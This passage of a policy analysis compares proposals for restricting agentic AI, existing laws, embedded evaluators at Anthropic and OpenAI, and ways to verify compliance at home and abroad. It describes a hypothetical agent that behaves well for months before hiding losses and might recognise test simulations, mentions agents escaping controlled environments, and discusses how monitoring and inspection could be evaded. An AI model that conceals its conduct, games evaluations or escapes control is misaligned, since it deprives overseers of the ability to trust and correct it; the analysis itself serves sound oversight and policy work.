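The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compares this plan to the US Federal Aviation Administration's testing regime for aircraft, but the comparison makes the plan sound a little stricter than it is. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the regulator has certified the design, so unanswered questions keep the aircraft out of service. Anthropic summarises its plan as letting the government block models that pose a significant risk, so a model with unclear test results could probably still go on sale.

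A bigger gap is that the power to block covers only deployment. Unless "deployment" includes a company's internal use, the company could still use a blocked model to automate AI research, which Anthropic counts among the four dangers.

Dario Amodei's November outline, which proposes five principles for legislation, would partly close this gap. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to keep AI from completely taking over its own improvement, and it would slow progress at the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would start as a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, a longer, legally binding version of Anthropic's 14-day trial. It would restrict what a company does with a new model in its own laboratory.

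A waiting period is simple because nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous. For the same reason, it does little to reward safety. The company must wait 90 days whether its model is aligned or misaligned, and may then use the model unless another rule forbids it.

Of these four proposals, only the ban by Cohen and colleagues targets agency. The bill and Anthropic's framework mainly target capability, although the bill's reference to planning and carrying out a takeover also involves agency to some extent. Amodei's speed limit targets how quickly companies use one model to build the next. None of the four requires proof of alignment before a company can build an agent. The bill could come closest in practice, since a company would first need the department's permission, and the department could demand such proof.

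### One agent under four sets of rules

Suppose a company with $5 billion in annual sales wants an agent that can run an online shop for six months. It starts with a chat model it already sells and trains it further, rewarding it for the profit at the end of each simulated six months. The total training, including the original chat model's, comes to 2 × 10^26 operations.

| Stage | Cohen and colleagues | Sanders and Casar's bill | Anthropic's framework | Amodei's principles |
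|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Don't build it if its capability would exceed the regulator's limit | Wait for the pause to end, then submit a plan and get permission | No permission needed | Assess the risks |
| During training | Report how it uses controlled resources | Allow the department to monitor for dangerous capabilities | Protect the model and the computers from theft | Give embedded evaluators access |
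| Before release | Nothing to release if the ban applies | Get approval | Test for the four dangers and get an outside review | Complete tests and audits |
| Use in building the next model | Forbidden if the ban applies | Forbidden if the agent replaces human developers | Assess the risk | Wait 60 to 90 days |

Under the first proposal, the company could redesign the agent, for example by rewarding each day's work separately and having the shop's owner set new goals every morning. This would probably take the agent outside the ban, at least until a customer automated the goal-setting. The same change would help much less under the bill, because the model would be just as large and nearly as capable.

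Anthropic's framework would let the company train the agent at once, but testing it properly could take a long time. If the agent behaves well for four months and starts to hide losses in the fifth, a three-week test won't reveal this. The company could run a simulated shop faster than a real one, but the agent might recognise the simulation. Even with a 90-day waiting period, evaluators watching a real shop would see at most half of the agent's 180-day job before the company could use the agent to build its successor.

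A narrower bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, is about agents but would require nothing of this company. The bill, by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish guidelines on how organisations can safely deploy agents. Common Dreams notes that these guidelines would be voluntary.

### What existing law requires

No existing law in Europe or the United States requires a company to prove alignment before it trains an agent. The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can fine a developer or order a model off the market. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027,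 and Illinois' SB 315 are similar. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, counts three states with "frontier safety framework statutes". Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order in September to speed up a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Under all these laws, the company with the six-month agent could start training immediately, as long as it assessed the risks, described its precautions and kept to them.

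### Lost benefits

The cost of a pause depends mainly on how long it lasts. Congress would have to fund the new department, the Senate would have to confirm its head, and its rules would have to survive lawsuits, so two years seems an optimistic estimate. If METR's time horizon, the length of task an agent can finish, would otherwise have kept doubling every seven months, a two-year pause would forgo roughly an elevenfold increase. By Sytsma's estimate for RAND, whose assumptions favour agents, two years of delay might cost a little more than one year's GDP.

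Casar replies that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, and he is enthusiastic about possible medical breakthroughs. Pausing only some systems reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it, because the paused systems include those that could do the most research.

Supporters have a better reply, which compares the loss with the danger. If a catastrophe would cost the equivalent of 100 years of GDP, a pause that costs 1.2 years of GDP breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1.2 percentage points. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.5% should reject that pause however well it works, while someone who puts it at 20% needs the pause to remove only about 6% of the risk. Much of the argument about lost benefits therefore depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and whether a pause would prevent it or only postpone it.

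### Rules written by the companies they bind

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The thresholds in Anthropic's framework partly answer these critics because they exempt small firms. The exemption may be too generous, since a start-up with no sales that spent $900 million on research could train a model far above 10^25 operations and have no duties under the framework.

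A pause on training could protect the leaders more than Anthropic's framework would. OpenAI and Anthropic could probably keep selling their existing models, while a newcomer couldn't train a better one. The department could reduce this advantage by letting newcomers train models up to the level of existing products, but it would then have more companies to watch.

The companies' interests are easier to see in the details of pre-emption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that OpenAI's proposed framework describes pre-emption in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and outside assessors that the rest of the framework depends on. If Congress enacted the detailed parts first, the states would lose their powers before a federal system existed to replace them. Anthropic would accept pre-emption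 only from a federal law at least as strong as its own framework. That condition is better, although it would judge federal law against a company's proposal.

### Power in the hands of the state

A law that stopped companies from building the most capable agents could leave the government as the only body able to build them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the race to superintelligence, welcomes the seriousness of Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. But MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes that the bill leaves open even nationalisation as a way of "preventing or managing" superintelligence.

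LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* gives a good reason to worry about government use of AI under any president. Soldiers and civil servants have values and interests that limit what a president can make them do, but AI systems in the same jobs might carry out every order. LawAI suggests giving Congress a say over major government uses of AI, loosely modelled on the Senate's role in confirming senior officials. A ban on dangerous agents should also bind the government's own laboratories and contractors, because a misaligned agent is no safer when it works for the government.

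Officials can exercise this power even without a new law, however. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Trump administration regularly blocks releases of frontier models on criteria it hasn't specified. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reports Representative Ted Lieu's complaint that the Commerce Department had to make awkward use of an export law to hold back Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models temporarily. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would limit officials as well as companies.

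### Definitions that age

A commentary in Lawfare objects that many state and federal bills treat AI as a static technology, so their definitions may not cover future models. Definitions already cause trouble in existing law. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the duty to report serious incidents in Europe depends on a single definition. OpenAI didn't report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the duty covers may be part of the reason.

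Under Representative Sam Liccardo's proposal, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would set a standard for each kind of risk based on the industry's best safety practices, and raise it as those practices improved. A company whose model met the standard would be protected from liability under state law for that risk. This is a sensible way to keep up with security methods, where the best company's practices may well be good enough. It would work badly for alignment, because if every company's tests fail to detect a deceptive agent, the company with the best tests would still be protected.

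A flexible standard also gives officials more discretion, which people worried about state power will dislike. One compromise is to write the numbers into the law but make them expire after two years, so that Congress has to renew or replace them. If Congress were late, a limit on the most capable agents could lapse just when they were improving fastest.

### What the states and Congress have done

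The lawmakers behind the three state laws don't expect government to move fast enough. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), issued on 3 September, calls on all frontier laboratories to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The companies would negotiate the framework together, let third parties verify it, and keep cooperating until progress on alignment and safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capability.

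This condition is closer to the proposal to refrain than anything in the laws the five lawmakers sponsored. They write that coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, though they don't want it to replace legislation. Their letter can't protect the companies from federal competition law, so a company that followed its advice literally would face the usual legal risks of an agreement between rivals.

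In June, President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In September, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". His administration therefore opposes a general duty to get permission, although its officials hold back individual models.

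The superintelligence bill was unlikely from the start to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, Fortune reported, and it has remained in committee. Its sponsors wanted to make it a top priority if Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. The bill expires when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce it again. Even if a Democratic Congress then passed it, Trump could veto it until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require many Republican votes.

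Wu reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (2026) that the sponsors also see the ban as a top priority for potential Democratic presidential candidates, which fits this timetable better. The sponsors have some support inside the industry, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. But Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that a more measured approach was necessary, though he praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously.

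Narrower bills probably have a better chance of passing. In September, a bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders to fast-track pending AI oversight bills after agents had escaped from controlled environments. Lieu's bill would make companies report incidents to the government and prepare a formal response, ranging from a slowdown to a complete shutdown. It would help after an accident, but wouldn't require anyone to show that an agent was aligned before building it.

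Britain also has a bill against superintelligence, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI and introduced by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. It is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that these very rarely become law.

Casar says that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. A domestic law would solve the problem of competition among American companies, but these opponents will want to know what it would do about laboratories in other countries and how anyone would find out what those laboratories were training.

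## How compliance could be checked, at home and abroad

Suppose a law forbids building any agent that can keep an online shop running for six months, and a company says it is only training a better chat model. The data centre looks the same from outside whether or not the claim is true. To check it, someone has to see which tasks the company trains the model on, which behaviour it rewards, and what the finished model does inside the company.

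### Chips and training runs

Counting chips is the easiest check from a distance. A frontier training run needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and few companies can make them. An inspector can compare the makers' sales records with the chips a company declares and the electricity its buildings use. If 10,000 chips each perform 10^15 useful operations a second, they can do about 8 × 10^25 in 90 days, so their owner can't have used them to finish a run of 10^27 operations in that time.

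The count misses smuggled chips and chips that the company rents abroad under another name. It would also have missed Anthropic's recent acceleration, which METR did not attribute to faster growth in training compute, according to The Indian Express.

The main problem with using compute to check a rule about agents is that it shows the size of a training run but not whether the model is learning to act. The company could take a chat model it already owns and train it on simulated shops with a small fraction of the original computation. A customer who adds tools and a loop to the model uses no training compute. The pattern of chip activity can also mislead, because in reinforcement learning the chips spend much of their time running the model to produce attempts, which may look like ordinary customer traffic.

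### Training tasks and agent use

An inspector learns much more from the training environments, which include the tasks, the tools the model may use and the rules for reward. For example, a developer would find it hard to explain a simulated shop that rewards the model after 180 days as training for a chatbot.

A company may have too many tasks for anyone to read, so the inspector has to sample them. If 1% of 100,000 tasks break the rule, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only ten tasks break it, the chance falls to 3%. Sampling also fails if the company leaves forbidden tasks off the list the inspector samples from, or if the model learns to persist for months from short tasks that are each legal.

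Records of agent use can catch some of what this misses by showing how many actions an agent takes before a person steps in and how much computing each job uses. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic gave METR some data of this kind, including its spending on agents over time and internal documents about autonomous research. Such records cover the internal research that the proposal to refrain most needs to restrict. They don't cover a copy of the model running on somebody else's computers. A company can also have the evidence without understanding it, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face.

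### Employees who report

Employees often know a project's purpose, which logs may not record. Suppose 200 people know about a forbidden training run, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 98%. With 20 people, the chance falls to 33%, so a company that wanted to cheat would keep the team small.

People who report violations risk their careers and often valuable shares. OpenAI's exit agreements used to threaten departing staff with the loss of vested equity if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped those terms in 2024, after they became public. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. An engineer who builds the simulated shop might not qualify. A law against building certain agents should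 protect anyone who reports one, including contractors, and let them show confidential records to the regulator.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators could combine all these checks, because they can read the training tasks, look at the logs and talk to staff. Anthropic, the first company to promise such evaluators access, announced in October that it had let in six METR employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The last exclusion matters less for a rule about agents, since evaluators can learn more about agency from the training tasks than from the architecture.

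Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Evaluators in lower tiers have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs permission to publish.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. The article compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Unlike the banks, however, Anthropic chose its own inspectors. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that big banks get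 whole teams and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He is probably right about a full audit, but six people might well be enough to check one narrow rule, such as the 14-day waiting period.

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own its shares. This removes one conflict of interest, but evaluators still need the company to invite them back. METR's pilot with four companies, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, shows this problem. METR tried not to encourage striking comparisons between the companies, and one reader pointed to a footnote saying that companies could leave the process silently at any time.

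The embedded team doesn't seem to have published any findings by early December. The best evidence of what such access can reveal comes from METR's 11-week study of acceleration, which Anthropic's Sam McCandlish describes as separate from the team's work, according to ETV Bharat. METR read both the public and private versions of the August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The private version added that an overall acceleration of more than a factor of two seemed plausible, Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Outsiders could not have found this difference without access to the private version.

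Even so, METR's access was limited. Mowshowitz quotes its account of about 15 interviews, which followed a scope agreed beforehand and excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. For this study, Anthropic could also redact anything that wasn't already public. The embedded team has better terms on paper, but they won't have helped the public much if its first report is just as heavily redacted.

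A government could obtain the redacted material. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and he wants Congress to see the full report. Elected officials could then check METR's reasoning without rival companies seeing the details.

### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their work:

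- Apollo Research assesses the four claims about models subverting their developers, with access to some models that OpenAI hasn't released.
- Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- METR assesses alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

METR's assignment comes closest to the inspection that a rule about agents would need, because it covers a training run that might produce an agent. OpenAI says that assessors can see training data, source code and partly trained models, depending on the evaluation.

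Critics say the assessors' access falls short of the employee-like access Sam Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule defeats much of the purpose of the access, since employees with the most to report may be especially reluctant to let managers know.

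OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this, but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. The programme seems useful as a pilot for improving safety work, but it would be inadequate for checking whether OpenAI is building something forbidden, because OpenAI decides in advance what each assessor may look at.

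California may learn more through the courts. It sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, though usually only after the harm has happened.

### A draft agreement led by the United States and China

The most detailed plan for checking other countries comes from researchers at MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, the first members of its governing council. Other countries would join for security and access to AI, or under pressure such as sanctions. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

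| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 | Free |

These limits are strict enough that nobody could train another model on the scale of China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could still use existing models.

The coalition would find existing chips through sales records, intelligence work, power monitoring, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. It would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips to check whether they were running existing models or training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might do some of this checking.

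If each H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, a developer cheating with an exempt cluster of 16 could exceed the lower limit of 10^22 operations in about a week, but would need almost two years to exceed the upper limit of 10^24.

Scher and colleagues believe the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that progress in AI could weaken it. They admit that the political will doesn't exist, and that the agreement would mean giving up the American lead, forgoing useful AI and risking leaks of secrets to inspectors.

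Their draft only partly fits the proposal to refrain from building agents. It would ban training large new chat models, which the proposal would allow, and it would let people run existing models, some of which already work as agents. Restricting agents would still require the inspections of tasks and use, which a country is likely to resist more than a count of its chips.

### How a fixed limit loses force

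Suppose better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability threefold each year. After t years, a run at a fixed limit C produces a model as good as one that would take

C × 3^t

operations at the start. With C = 10^24, the limit weakens quickly:

| Years | What a run at the limit is worth in year-0 operations | Limit needed to hold ability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 |
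| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 |

Lowering the limit each year would solve the problem in principle, but compliance would become much harder to check. At the start, the 16 exempt chips would need almost two years for a run of 10^24 operations. They could train an equally good model in about 80 days after two years, and in three days after five. By then the coalition would have to search for single racks of chips instead of data centres. If AI doubled the pace of this progress, the computation needed to train an equally good model would fall ninefold a year, and the limit would weaken as much in two and a half years as it otherwise would in five.

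For this reason, Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research on better training methods. If that slowed the fall to 1.2-fold a year, a fixed limit would weaken only about 2.5-fold in five years instead of 243-fold. But inspectors would find a research ban the hardest part of the plan to verify, since a few people can work out an idea on paper and test it on a small model. The ban would also restrict what scientists may study, and some of the forbidden work might have helped with alignment.

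### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed to much less. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. Another exchange is due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

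Before the US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could be a useful start, because inspectors from two countries can't enforce a common standard until they agree on what a test result means.

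After the meeting on 19 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports this and also cites the Chinese state news agency, which said Xi asked for cooperation to keep AI under human control. The agreement would restrict one use of agents, but neither account mentions a way to check compliance. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* adds that the details of the incident channel were still unsettled that day, and that Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI.

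Chips remain a source of conflict. Three days before the summit, the United States announced a rule requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule was meant to keep Chinese firms from using such chips in other countries' data centres. China threatened countermeasures. Licences create records of where chips go, which an agreement could use later, but a country may be reluctant to declare its chips to a rival that is trying to cut off its supply.

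### Whether restraint hands over the lead

The obvious objection to restraint is that a less careful country will build the forbidden agents first. Scher and colleagues want a halt but accept much of this argument. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that if both countries paused without wider enforcement, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Dario Amodei's estimate of the American lead is similar. Both estimates are rough, and comparing released models may understate the lead, since Anthropic's best models are internal. Few researchers would expect to solve alignment in six months, so the objection holds against a long pause by one country alone.

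Open models make a ban harder to enforce. If a Chinese company published the weights of a model six months behind the frontier, a domestic ban could delay the public's access to that level of capability but not prevent it. A government would also have to restrict the use of downloaded models, which is much harder than policing a few large laboratories.

The objection is weaker against a country that slows down without stopping. If a country with a nine-month lead moved at half its rival's speed, it would stay ahead for 18 months. In practice it might stay ahead longer, because followers copy some of what the leader does. Mowshowitz doubts that China would push the frontier much further by itself. By Mowshowitz's account, Amodei also argues that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei therefore wants to combine cooperation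 on safety with strict export controls on chips, according to his November essay. The controls could allow more time for caution, though they may also make China less willing to cooperate.

Whether a careful country should use up its lead depends on how much the extra time reduces the total risk. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if the careful country builds the first very capable agent and 20% if its rival does, and the rival has a 10% chance of building it first. The total risk is 11%. Now suppose the careful country takes an extra year, which lowers its own risk to 6% but raises the rival's chance of being first to 30%. The total risk falls to 10.2%, so the delay is just worthwhile. If the rival's chance rose above about 36%, the delay would increase the total risk. The calculation counts only catastrophes, so someone who greatly fears the rival controlling even an agent that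 works as intended would accept less delay.

An agreement that both countries could verify would avoid this trade-off, because either could slow down without giving up any lead it had. Scher and colleagues warn that verification gets harder the longer governments wait, as chips spread to more places and AI speeds up its own development.
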